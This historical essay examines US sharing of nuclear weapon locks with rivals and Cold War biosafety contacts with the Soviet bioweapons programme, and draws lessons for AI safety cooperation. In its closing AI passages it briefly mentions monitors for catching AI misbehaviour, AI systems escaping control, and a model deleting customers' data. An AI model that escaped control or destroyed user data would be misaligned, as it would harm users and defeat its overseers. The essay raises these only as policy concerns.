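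Moscow had reason to welcome American locks too. In January 1965 the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, threatened countermeasures if NATO created a shared nuclear force that included West Germany (Kramer 1995, *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*). News that a West German officer could not fire an American warhead without a code from Washington would have reassured Soviet leaders.

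### How the idea reached Moscow

On 19 December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, discussed the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. A public speech was convenient because Soviet officials could read it and no American had to give anything to a foreign government. Americans also explained the idea to Soviet counterparts in person, at a Pugwash meeting and another meeting in Chicago. They shared only the concept, so Soviet engineers had to design the lock themselves.

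The Soviet Union eventually adopted such locks. Its early weapons had none, and units compared the codes in an order with codes the General Staff had sent them in advance. Blocking devices came "much later", according to Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces. Kramer dates the first electronic locks on strategic missiles to the second half of the 1960s, and those on tactical (battlefield) weapons to the early or middle 1970s. The Los Angeles Times (1991), citing the American nuclear command expert Bruce Blair and others, reported that by 1991 all long-range Soviet weapons on land and at sea had electronic locks that needed codes from the leadership.

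American practice was not far ahead. In 1974 the defense secretary found that various tactical weapons still had no permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use. Blair (2015) says that until 1977 the unlock code for Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based long-range missiles, was eight zeros, and that every launch crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. If Blair is right, the United States was undermining some of its own locks while recommending locks to its enemy.

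It is much less certain that the Americans caused the Soviet change. Kramer traces the change to the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which made Soviet leaders fear for their control over their own weapons. Fidel Castro urged Moscow to launch a nuclear strike if the United States invaded Cuba. The Soviet commander on the island, General Issa Pliev, asked for permission to move warheads closer to the missiles and to prepare tactical missiles for launch. Moscow refused, and Pliev obeyed, but no device on the weapons would have stopped him. Until the crisis, Soviet leaders had thought that storing warheads apart from their missiles was a sufficient safeguard. The most important documents were in Moscow, where access was poor, so Kramer worked from Eastern European archives, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

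McNaughton spoke less than two months after the crisis, so historians can hardly separate the effect of the American suggestion from the effect of the scare on Soviet leaders. Also, a coded switch is simple enough to grasp from a short description, so Soviet engineers could easily have thought of it themselves once their leaders wanted one. The American suggestion may have led the Soviets to adopt locks a few years earlier, or it may have made no difference. A speech and a few conversations took so little effort that they were probably worth trying even if the chance of success was small.

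The Soviets were ahead of the Americans in one respect. According to the Los Angeles Times, their operational missiles carried explosive charges that could destroy a missile launched by accident or flying off course, whereas American missiles carried them only on test flights. A country that shares its safety practices with a rival may also learn from the rival's.

### Ding's theory

In a 2024 article, *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asked why the United States shared safety technology with some nuclear rivals and withheld it from others. His answer starts from tacit knowledge, know-how that people can't write down and have to learn by working together. His central claim, which an interviewer quotes in Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, is that scientists need robust technical cooperation before they trust each other enough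 to share it.

Ding thinks a state can share a simple device by explaining the concept, as the Americans did with the early PAL, but a complex device is harder to share. By the 1990s PALs worked together with other warhead safety features, including components that fail early in a fire so that the weapon cannot go off. To help a foreign laboratory install such a system, American scientists would have to know how that laboratory's warheads work and where they are weak. The foreign scientists could also learn about American warheads from the advice. Neither side is likely to take such risks with strangers. Earlier joint work on less sensitive problems gives scientists a chance to learn whom they can trust and what not to discuss.

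American help to France in the early 1970s shows how tacit knowledge can pass between countries. French scientists described their work on PALs, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. This "negative guidance", as the Americans called it, let them steer the French without giving them a design, but it required regular meetings and the French had to be willing to reveal unfinished work. Both were easier because France was an ally.

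Ding compares four cases in which the other country was a rival or at least not an ally that Washington fully trusted.

| Case | Technology in question | Earlier joint technical work | What the United States did | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Early PALs, simple enough to explain in a speech | Very little | Described the concept | Soviet forces later adopted locks (level 3), possibly for other reasons |
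| China, 1990–1999 | Modern PALs | Visits by weapons scientists, then a few joint projects on guarding nuclear material | Refused to help with PALs | Better protection of civilian nuclear material (level 3), but no known American help with locks |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Modern PALs | Very little | Refused to share PALs, but supplied training and security equipment | Pakistan reportedly built its own locks (level 3) |
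| Russia, 1994–2007 | Warhead safety and security more broadly | Joint measurements of nuclear tests in 1988, laboratory visits from 1992 | Exchanged technical information under a formal agreement | At least shared terms (level 2), with most changes in practice hidden by secrecy |

American lawyers objected to giving Pakistan nuclear locks, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden "kill switch" that Washington could use to disable their weapons. The United States instead spent about $100 million between 2001 and 2007 on aid such as helicopters, night-vision devices and training for the arsenal's guards. This aid required far less trust because Pakistan could use it without showing any American a warhead.

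### From a joint experiment to warhead safety

The Russian exchange grew out of a dispute about measuring explosions. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the American government doubted that seismometers alone could verify Soviet compliance. In 1988 the two governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September. American scientists lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the scientists calculated the bomb's power from how fast the cable shortened. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

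American seismologists had worked around Semipalatinsk in 1986, but they were private scientists. The 1988 experiment brought together people who designed and tested nuclear weapons. They had to agree on where to drill, which instruments to allow and how to keep those instruments from recording secrets about the bomb. Any later exchange about warheads would raise similar problems on a larger scale.

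In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of the American weapons laboratories began visiting their Russian counterparts. Both sides worried about the security of nuclear material in Russia, which could barely pay its scientists. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, writes that the two countries could work as equals because both had decades of experience and huge arsenals. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* describes how he tried to build a similar relationship with China.

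### China's requests

In 1982 Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Agnew, the first Westerner to go there, walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples, which American scientists wanted for interpreting seismic signals from Chinese tests. He also brought back a request for help with PALs. Officials at the Energy Department refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

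Ding doubts, with good reason, that legal reasons decided the matter. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, but China counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it tested a bomb before 1967. The United States also found a way to help France. When the question of helping China with PALs came up again in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because the help would reveal too much about American weapon designs.

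In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues concluded that the designers of China's arsenal had concentrated on reliability and left safety to operating procedures. A weapon is "one-point safe" if an accident that sets off its explosive at a single point will not cause a significant nuclear explosion, and China's weapons did not seem to meet this standard. They also apparently lacked insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. Chinese scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer, and China says that it demonstrated insensitive explosives in its test of July 1996. It probably made this improvement without American help.

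Hecker visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, in October 1994. He then recommended a programme that would begin with basic science, to build trust between the scientists, and also cover control of nuclear material and weapon safety. The Chinese scientists had expressed particular interest in safety. But most officials in Washington worried about espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department limited the cooperation to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material, and an interagency committee supervised every contact. Hecker writes that, as a result, Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists.

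The restriction left the two sides wanting different things. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on nuclear material protection and related subjects. The rest mostly looked after the weapons, and their leaders wanted to work with Americans on fundamental science. Such joint work might have built the trust that Ding considers necessary, but some topics on the Chinese list, such as shock waves and computational physics, are also useful for designing warheads.

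### The joint projects and the Cox Report

Within these limits the two countries made some progress. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The most important was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian laboratory in Beijing. American and Chinese specialists showed officials how to combine material accounting (measuring and recording nuclear material so that staff notice if any goes missing) with physical protection (guards, barriers and sensors to prevent theft).

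A political scandal ended the programme the following year. In 1998 the US House of Representatives had set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, and the committee then turned to espionage at the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The press soon linked the theft to Los Alamos and to one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

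Scholars at Stanford criticised the Cox Report for factual errors and unwarranted conclusions. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that Chinese spies had obtained classified information, which had probably sped up parts of China's programme. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also recommended assessing the laboratory contacts separately, because they might help with safety and nonproliferation.

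The joint projects can't have been the source of the leak, since they began two years after the informant came forward. Earlier contacts are harder to rule out, because Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978. But Hecker notes that nobody has proved the allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

China responded to the Cox Report by cutting off contact between its weapons scientists and the American laboratories. Hu told Hecker that the accusations had humiliated the founders of the Chinese programme, because even their friends and relatives believed they had relied on stolen secrets. In 2004 China offered to resume contact if the Energy Department stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The head of the American nuclear weapons agency could get Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial", and the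 exchange between weapons laboratories never resumed.

### What China adopted

Civilian cooperation survived. The two countries held another demonstration of material protection in 2005. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they worked together on radioactive sources and improved physical protection at eleven facilities near Olympic venues. In 2011 they agreed to set up a Center of Excellence in Beijing to train people in nuclear security. The center opened in March 2016.

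By then the wider relationship was already weakening. After 2013 China severely restricted foreign travel for its nuclear experts, so most of Stanford University's workshops with them had to take place in China. The pandemic interrupted these in 2020 (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*). Hecker now calls US–China military and technical cooperation in the nuclear field "essentially nonexistent". The centre therefore lost much of the American partnership that had helped to create it.

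Hecker believes that the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. His best evidence is what he saw at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, where security and safety practices were lax or absent in 1994 but had changed dramatically by the time he had made some forty visits to China. Chinese specialists who had trained at American laboratories in the 1980s and early 1990s also set up accounting systems at the country's first two nuclear power plants, which makes it plausible that this contact changed Chinese practice.

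The evidence is weaker for the military sites. Hecker thinks they learned from the civilian institute, but he is not sure how much they adopted, because the Americans lost contact with them after 1999. He also helped create both the programme he is judging and the Stanford workshops, so his account of the workshops with Larry Brandt is not an independent check.

Independent evidence on security inside Chinese facilities is scarce, and outside assessments of the broader relationship are less favourable. Brad Roberts of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reviewed Track 1.5 nuclear dialogues with China in 2020 and found that they had improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrine and terminology but had produced no sustained change in policy. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that China built its civilian nuclear industry partly by systematically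 acquiring foreign technology, and that officials put growth ahead of safety. This argument concerns reactors, so it does not contradict Hecker on the protection of nuclear material, but it suggests that a country can learn a safety practice from foreigners without making safety a priority.

China might also have improved without the United States. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, and Hecker says its work with the agency was essential too. American help probably made the civilian improvements faster and better, though how much faster is unknown.

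### Trust, politics or fear of proliferation?

Ding's theory fits his four cases, but so do other explanations. The main ones are that the United States withheld technology when sharing it would have been politically damaging at home, or when the recipient might have used it to build better weapons or help other countries acquire them.

Fear of political backlash does not explain the Soviet case well. American officials discussed the locks publicly within months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when helping Moscow should have been very unpopular, though a speech about American weapons hardly looked like foreign aid. The Chinese request of 1982 is better evidence against this explanation. American officials refused it even though Washington and Beijing were cooperating against the Soviet Union and the Reagan administration had frequent scientific contacts with China. Politics explains the later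 Chinese case much better. Officials restricted the laboratory exchange programme because they feared espionage, and the Bush administration would not call it beneficial even when it wanted to restart it.

Proliferation risk is a more serious rival to Ding's theory. The Soviet Union and Russia had enormous arsenals, and learning about American locks would have done little to make their weapons more dangerous. China was still developing smaller warheads, and American officials suspected it of helping Pakistan. Pakistan had only just tested its first weapons, and its leading nuclear engineer, A. Q. Khan, was selling technology abroad. So this explanation also predicts that the United States would share with Moscow and refuse China and Pakistan. The exchange with Russia in the 1990s is some evidence against it, because it went ahead even though unpaid Russian scientists might have sold what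 they learned. But those scientists already knew how to build advanced weapons, so American advice on safety would not have added much to what they could sell.

Four cases are too few to show which of the three explanations is right, and the explanations overlap. In China's case, fear of espionage and proliferation led officials to restrict the scientific work that might have built trust. Lack of trust may then have been the immediate reason for withholding safety technology, but politics had partly caused it. A government that wants to share complex safety technology later therefore has to protect the earlier, less sensitive contacts from political attack.

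Long cooperation between scientists does not seem to produce safety exchanges unless at least one side wants them. Hecker finds that Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories have worked together since the early 1990s, but a review of open Russian sources found plenty of weapons-related science and very little on safety, security or the control of nuclear material. Secrecy may hide some exchanges on these subjects, and Hecker's team guessed in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

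### Could safer weapons be more dangerous?

Locks might also encourage a government to take more risks. Commanders who fear theft or misuse keep warheads in guarded bunkers, away from the missiles. Once the warheads have locks, these commanders may feel able to mount them on missiles or spread them among more units.

Suppose a warhead in a bunker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unauthorized use each year, and a warhead mounted on a missile has a 10 in 100,000 chance. A lock that prevents 80 percent of unauthorized uses cuts the mounted warhead's risk to 2 in 100,000. If the country was going to mount its warheads anyway, the lock removes most of that risk. But if the generals mount them only because they have the lock, the risk doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000. The warheads would also be ready to fire sooner in a crisis, when leaders might act on a false alarm, and a lock would not stop a launch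 they ordered by mistake.

There is American precedent for this worry. Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until they had plans to install PALs, according to the National Security Archive. The locks then made it easier to spread American weapons across Europe. The Soviet Union, however, did not need locks to spread its weapons. Between 1965 and 1967 it arranged to station warheads in Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, years before its tactical weapons had electronic locks.

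The effect of giving a rival locks therefore depends on what the rival plans to do with its weapons. Hecker describes China's force as now moving towards greater readiness. If China is doing this for reasons unrelated to locks, such as fear of an American first strike, good locks would make its arsenal safer. The argument against helping is stronger for a country that keeps its warheads in storage because it does not trust its own controls.

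### Seat belts and automatic brakes

Car safety offers a useful comparison for AI. A seat belt is simple enough for a rival manufacturer to copy after looking at one. When Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959, it let other companies use the patent. Automatic braking is much harder to copy, because the system has to distinguish a child from a plastic bag and avoid braking hard on a motorway for no reason. Engineers achieve this by testing particular sensors in particular cars over a long period, and much of what they learn would also help a competitor build a self-driving car.

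Some AI safety practices, like seat belts, are simple enough to copy from a description. A laboratory can learn from a published paper, without years of joint research, that it should test a model for dangerous abilities before release or require two people to approve access to the weights. But the other side may well have read about such practices or thought of them already, as with the early nuclear weapon locks (PALs), so meetings add most when participants explain why a practice is worth the effort.

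Other methods are closer to automatic braking. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests without making it useless takes a lot of trial and error, and so does building a monitor that catches an AI system misbehaving without constant false alarms. To help a rival laboratory with either, engineers might have to see its models and discuss their own, and both sides could learn things that make their systems more capable. If Ding is right, such help would need years of joint work on safer topics first, and the Chinese nuclear case shows how easily one scandal can end that joint work.

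Safety methods can also become harder to share over time. In 1962 an American could explain a PAL without saying much about the warhead, but by the 1990s the lock was so closely tied to the rest of the weapon that officials feared explaining it would reveal the weapon's design. Similarly, an AI safety method that is simple enough to publish today may later depend on the details of a particular company's models, which is a reason to share simple methods early.

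Pakistan feared that American nuclear locks would contain a kill switch, which suggests sharing AI safety tools in a form the recipient can inspect or rebuild. A Chinese laboratory would have good reason to distrust a finished monitoring program from an American company, but it could write its own from a published description.

When even this is too sensitive, rivals can still work on the problem the technology is meant to solve. After 2014, the organisers of the Stanford workshops reasoned that China could already build whatever security equipment it wanted, so they concentrated on which threats the equipment should stop. Chinese experts had at first told Hecker that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and they changed their minds only after several visits and workshops. Discussions of how an AI system might escape control or help someone build a weapon could work the same way,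 with each side designing its own defences afterwards.

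## Scientific exchange without verification: biosafety and the Soviet biological weapons programme

Good air filters in an anthrax laboratory, like locks on nuclear weapons, protect both the country that installs them and its rival. American and Soviet biologists discussed such shared dangers from the 1970s onwards. During the same years, the Soviet government secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, in violation of a treaty it had helped to draft. American scientists who went to Moscow in 1986 to discuss that treaty found no sign of the programme, although they met at an institute that took part in it.

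The case involves two norms that people often confuse. Biosafety means keeping dangerous germs inside the laboratory, through filters, sealed rooms, vaccination and careful habits. The ban on biological weapons forbids governments to develop or stockpile germs for war, however carefully they handle them. A government can violate either norm while following the other, for example by running a weapons plant with excellent filters.

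Soviet leaders had their own reasons to care about biosafety, and they did not need foreigners to persuade them that their weapons research could endanger Moscow. In 1937 Abram Berlin, deputy director of a military biology institute near the city, caught plague during a vaccine experiment and travelled to the capital before he had symptoms. He infected two people there, and all three died. The Kremlin then moved the institute to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away, according to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016).

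### What the biologists exchanged

In the early 1970s American biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried about a plan at Stanford University to combine genes from bacteria with those of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The bacteria used in such experiments were a kind that lives in the human gut. Researchers voluntarily halted some of this work in 1974. In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on how to resume it (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991).

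Alexander Baev led the Soviet delegation, and a photograph held by the National Library of Medicine shows him at the conference. Three years earlier, he had helped set up the first Soviet laboratory for the molecular biology and genetics of microorganisms. So he heard the case for containment directly from the people who had made it, and he was senior enough to repeat it at home.

There is little evidence of what followed. Down To Earth's *Genetic engineering* (1995) reported that the Russian government was still debating a draft law to regulate recombinant DNA experiments, and that the pressure for it came from the Russian environmental scientist Alexei Yablokov. Soviet ministries could regulate laboratories by internal instruction, so the lack of a law doesn't show that there were no rules. But so little is known about where any such rules came from or how they were enforced that it is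 hard to credit Asilomar with them.

Other contacts left equally little evidence of any effect. American virologists toured institutes in Moscow and Leningrad in February 1974 to plan joint research on influenza and other viruses. In 1983 the World Health Organization published a laboratory biosafety manual for use in any country, but it is unclear whether it changed what Soviet laboratories did. Historians may yet find more evidence. *Biosafety as Political Discourse and Diplomatic Symbol* (2026), a conference paper on China's part in the early history of genetic engineering, points out that they have mostly told that history as a Western one.

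On the five-level scale, these exchanges certainly gave Soviet scientists knowledge of Western practice and probably some shared terms. They may also have made Soviet laboratories safer, but nobody has shown that they did.

### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, was among those who had pressed for this. When he visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre, an officer told him that anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson explains in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he concluded the last thing the United States should want was a strategic weapon that any country could afford. This was a reason to give up the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

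The Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries signed in April 1972, prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft had provided for on-site checks, but the text the Americans and Soviets agreed on left them out, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It was a mutual pledge, level 4 on the scale, with no means of reaching level 5.

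By then Moscow had already decided to break it. A secret decree of 1971 launched a new weapons programme based on genetic engineering, and another in 1973 created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made medicines and veterinary products as cover. Smithson (2025), who interviewed more than a hundred of the programme's scientists, reports in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that it came to employ about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites. The scientists tried, among other things, to make plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics.

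### Why contact did not stop the programme

Soviet physicists had used their access to the leadership to argue for limits on missile defence, but the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov used similar access to argue for biological weapons. He was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and had many contacts in the West.

Ovchinnikov seems to have wanted money for biology. Until 1964 the Soviet state had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biologists had fallen far behind. Around 1970 Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the party leadership that the country needed the new biotechnology for its defence. According to a story that may be apocryphal, he said the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

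The older Soviet weapons programme was stagnating in the late 1960s. Zilinskas reports that some military officials thought germ weapons unnecessary for a country with so many nuclear weapons and considered closing the programme. Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, won the argument by pointing to Western advances. Contact with Western science may therefore have done harm, though it probably did not matter much whether the contact was personal. Baev recalled that a 1969 paper in the journal *Nature* and news of American research funding alerted him to the new genetics, and he could have read about both in Moscow.

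Few of the scientists who met foreigners could have done anything about the programme. The General Staff controlled it through a special directorate, and Brezhnev left most military decisions to the Defence Ministry. Because the treaty made the work illegal, it was even more secret than the nuclear programme. Many recruits believed at first that they were doing ordinary research on bacteria or viruses. According to Smithson, those with the next level of clearance heard that the work was a defence against American weapons, and they learned only at the third level that they were making weapons themselves. Anyone who objected had no free press or parliament to turn to, and no senior scientist defected until 1989.

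Soviet officials also told each other that the Americans were cheating. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres, and complained that the tour was superficial. KGB officers told scientists in the Soviet programme that the United States was still developing biological weapons. By some accounts, American counterintelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. Soviet officials could also misread what Americans published openly. In 1970 a US Army journal published a doctor's speculative article on weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. An article like that in a Soviet military journal would almost always have had official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably assumed the American one did too.

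Not all Soviet officials sincerely believed in the American threat. The heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the United States had destroyed its biological weapons, and officials who wanted a larger Soviet programme had an interest in saying otherwise. For officials who did believe in the threat, a visiting American's denial was very weak evidence, since an American who was hiding a programme would have denied it too.

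Inspectors might have exposed the programme, but even they would have found it difficult. A fermenter that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a weapons laboratory looks like any other laboratory from above. Cross and Carus (2025) write in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* that US intelligence "grossly underestimated" the Soviet effort. They cite a former head of the US National Intelligence Council who considered this the worst American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

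### Talks at Ovchinnikov's institute

In October 1986 delegations from the American and Soviet academies of sciences met in Moscow to discuss biological weapons. Ovchinnikov's institute hosted them, though he was abroad. The institute's current director has said it was one of five Academy institutes that carried out the secret decrees, which he describes as a matter of "biosecurity".

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had advised the US government during the negotiation of the Convention, led the American delegation. In his opening statement he said he had always advised his government against biological weapons and believed any informed medical scientist would do the same. He feared governments that lacked such advice. But the Soviet government had pursued biological weapons on Ovchinnikov's scientific advice.

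According to the National Academy of Sciences summary (1986), the two sides quickly agreed that biological weapons had no rational military use for a superpower. But most of the Soviet delegates were civilian scientists who had received their first briefing on the subject about a week earlier, and the delegate from the Defence Ministry said nothing. The Americans had reached agreement with people who had little influence over the weapons and may have known nothing about them.

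The Soviet scientists were much more eager to discuss joint research. One proposed that the United States start by relaxing its limits on Soviet access to biotechnology. The Americans could reasonably see this as a way to build confidence, but any knowledge that reached the Academy's institutes might also have reached the weapons programme.

In the winter of 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year plan, costing about a billion dollars, to develop new germ weapons and build new production plants. Smithson bases this partly on the account of Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States. Yet in 1986 Gorbachev's government had let American seismologists work beside a nuclear test site. Even a leader who wanted disarmament could continue a secret programme when outsiders could not see it.

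The academies continued to meet, and in October 1989 the Soviets took the American delegation to the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad (National Academy of Sciences, 1989). The Americans had more access than before, but Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, exposed the programme to Western governments when he defected that year.

### The anthrax at Sverdlovsk

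The Americans also asked about Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals where anthrax had killed dozens of people in April and May 1979. Early in 1980, Western newspapers reported that a military laboratory there had accidentally released the bacteria. Soviet officials replied that the victims had eaten black-market meat from infected animals.

American intelligence analysts rejected this explanation at once, because it did not fit other evidence such as the roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound in the city. The CIA consulted Meselson, who was sceptical of the analysts. Much of their evidence was second-hand, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The United States had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin weapon called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that Meselson helped to discredit. Wampler and Blanton (2001),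 in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, suggest that this increased his doubts about Sverdlovsk.

Meselson asked for a meeting through the head of Pugwash, and in August 1986 Soviet officials invited him to Moscow to question doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. In October one of the doctors, Vladimir Nikiforov, gave the academies' meeting a two-hour lecture with slides of the autopsies and answered questions for another two hours the next day. Lederberg (1986) wrote afterwards that he had "very little doubt" that the doctors were describing intestinal anthrax, which people get from infected meat. He advised the United States to stop citing the epidemic as evidence of a treaty violation, but he treated the military laboratory as a separate question and suggested asking the Soviets to allow an inspection.

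In April 1988 Nikiforov and two colleagues toured the United States and spoke to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called their account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks, and he defended it before a Senate committee in 1989. The official account lasted from 1980 to 1992, and for the last six of those years some of the best-qualified scientists in the West supported it.

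The meat story was convincing because much of it was true. The doctors reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, and anthrax had killed livestock south of the city. They had treated the patients themselves, and some may have believed what they said. Nikiforov's assistant told the Americans that she had not known of any political dispute until 1986. But the senior member of the group, the deputy health minister Pyotr Burgasov, was a general who had helped to run the Soviet biological defence programme. According to NWA Online's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*, a local health official later said that he and his colleagues had known the story was "utter nonsense", and that KGB agents had taken medical records from his office. The Soviet state had chosen the witnesses and controlled the records, and the Americans could not visit the city.

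Meselson finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned the following year. Autopsy slides of tissue from between the lungs showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. His team then mapped where each victim had been and compared the map with wind records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that most victims lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military laboratory, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak. Livestock had died farther along the same line. The Soviet doctors had said in 1988 that about 70 percent of the patients came from the south of the city and its suburbs. Either a cloud of bacteria or contaminated meat from villages to the south could have explained that figure, and only the detailed map could show which was the cause.

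The Sverdlovsk anthrax release was a biosafety failure, caused when maintenance workers did not replace a filter. Afterwards the Soviet military closed the production plant there and moved the work to Stepnogorsk, an isolated town in Kazakhstan, where it built a plant that could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days. The move made the people of Sverdlovsk safer, but the weapons work continued despite the ban on biological weapons.

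### What opened after 1991, and what stayed closed

Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. As president of Russia, he told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention and that the military had caused the outbreak. In April he ordered Russia to comply. In May he complained that some of his experts had tried to hide the programme from him, and said in an interview, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush". The admission followed the collapse of the Soviet state and a defector's revelations, so the scientists' talks probably contributed little to it.

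In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let inspectors from each country visit sites in the others. Western teams saw several civilian plants in Russia over the next two years, and Russian teams visited American and British sites. The three governments could not agree on access to military laboratories, and the visits ended in the mid-1990s.

Funding gave American scientists more access. In 1995 the director of Biopreparat, whose laboratories badly needed customers, unexpectedly invited the US National Academy of Sciences to a meeting. The US Defense Department then paid for eight pilot research projects. American scientists began regularly visiting two former weapons institutes, VECTOR in Siberia and Obolensk near Moscow. Over more than a decade, the two countries ran over 200 joint projects in Russia, according to the National Academies' *Acceptable Limits on Biological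 Research* (2022). The United States also paid for safer and more secure storage and handling of dangerous germs at such institutes.

This work carried its own risks. American reviewers assessed more than 80 Russian research proposals and rejected about a tenth because the results might have helped someone build a weapon.

The military institutes never opened in the same way. Scientists from the Kirov institute attended a conference with Americans in the late 1990s but did not speak. In 1998 a Russian general publicly denied that the Sverdlovsk laboratory had caused the outbreak. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials have again claimed that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. In April 2025 the US government stated that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme. Secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to confirm, a problem the Convention left unsolved in 1972.

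Diplomats tried to add inspections to the Convention, but the United States abandoned the negotiations in 2001. Meselson, who joined the American delegation for one round, blames the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, which assumed that visits to factories would hurt its members. The head of the drug company Merck later told him that Merck would have welcomed the visits. Chemical companies, by contrast, had lent staff to help design the inspections that are part of the treaty on chemical weapons.

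### Avoiding accidents and trusting a rival

The Soviet Union adopted biosafety more fully than the ban on biological weapons, but it already had strong reasons to do so, and the effect of foreign contact before 1991 is unproven. Soviet officials signed the ban and gave speeches supporting it, but it did not change Soviet practice until the state collapsed, and perhaps not completely even then.

A hypothetical example shows why the two norms work so differently. Suppose better filters cost a government $1 million a year and cut the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The filters reduce expected accident losses by $9 million a year whatever the rival does, so the government should want a foreign scientist to explain how to fit them.

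Suppose that a government could save $1 billion by ending its weapons programme, but believes it would lose the equivalent of $20 billion if its rival secretly kept one. Ending the programme is worthwhile only if the government puts the chance that the rival is cheating below 5 percent. Friendly talks might build trust and lower its estimate from 50 percent to 20 percent, but it would still keep the programme. Inspections might lower the estimate below 5 percent.

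The United States gave up its biological weapons without inspecting anyone, because it thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal and might spread to poorer enemies. In the terms of the example, it put the loss from Soviet cheating far below $20 billion. Cross and Carus argue that low military usefulness explains better than any norm why so few states have had biological weapons. Restraint can therefore spread without verification if a rival becomes convinced that the weapon is useless to it. Some Soviet officials were close to that view in the late 1960s, but foreign scientists did not know there was a debate they could join.

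AI safety includes both kinds of norm. A Chinese company that stops its own model from deleting its customers' data benefits even if American companies are careless, so talking about methods could be enough to spread that norm. But a country that keeps a promise not to build a dangerous military system may fall behind a rival whose computers it cannot inspect.

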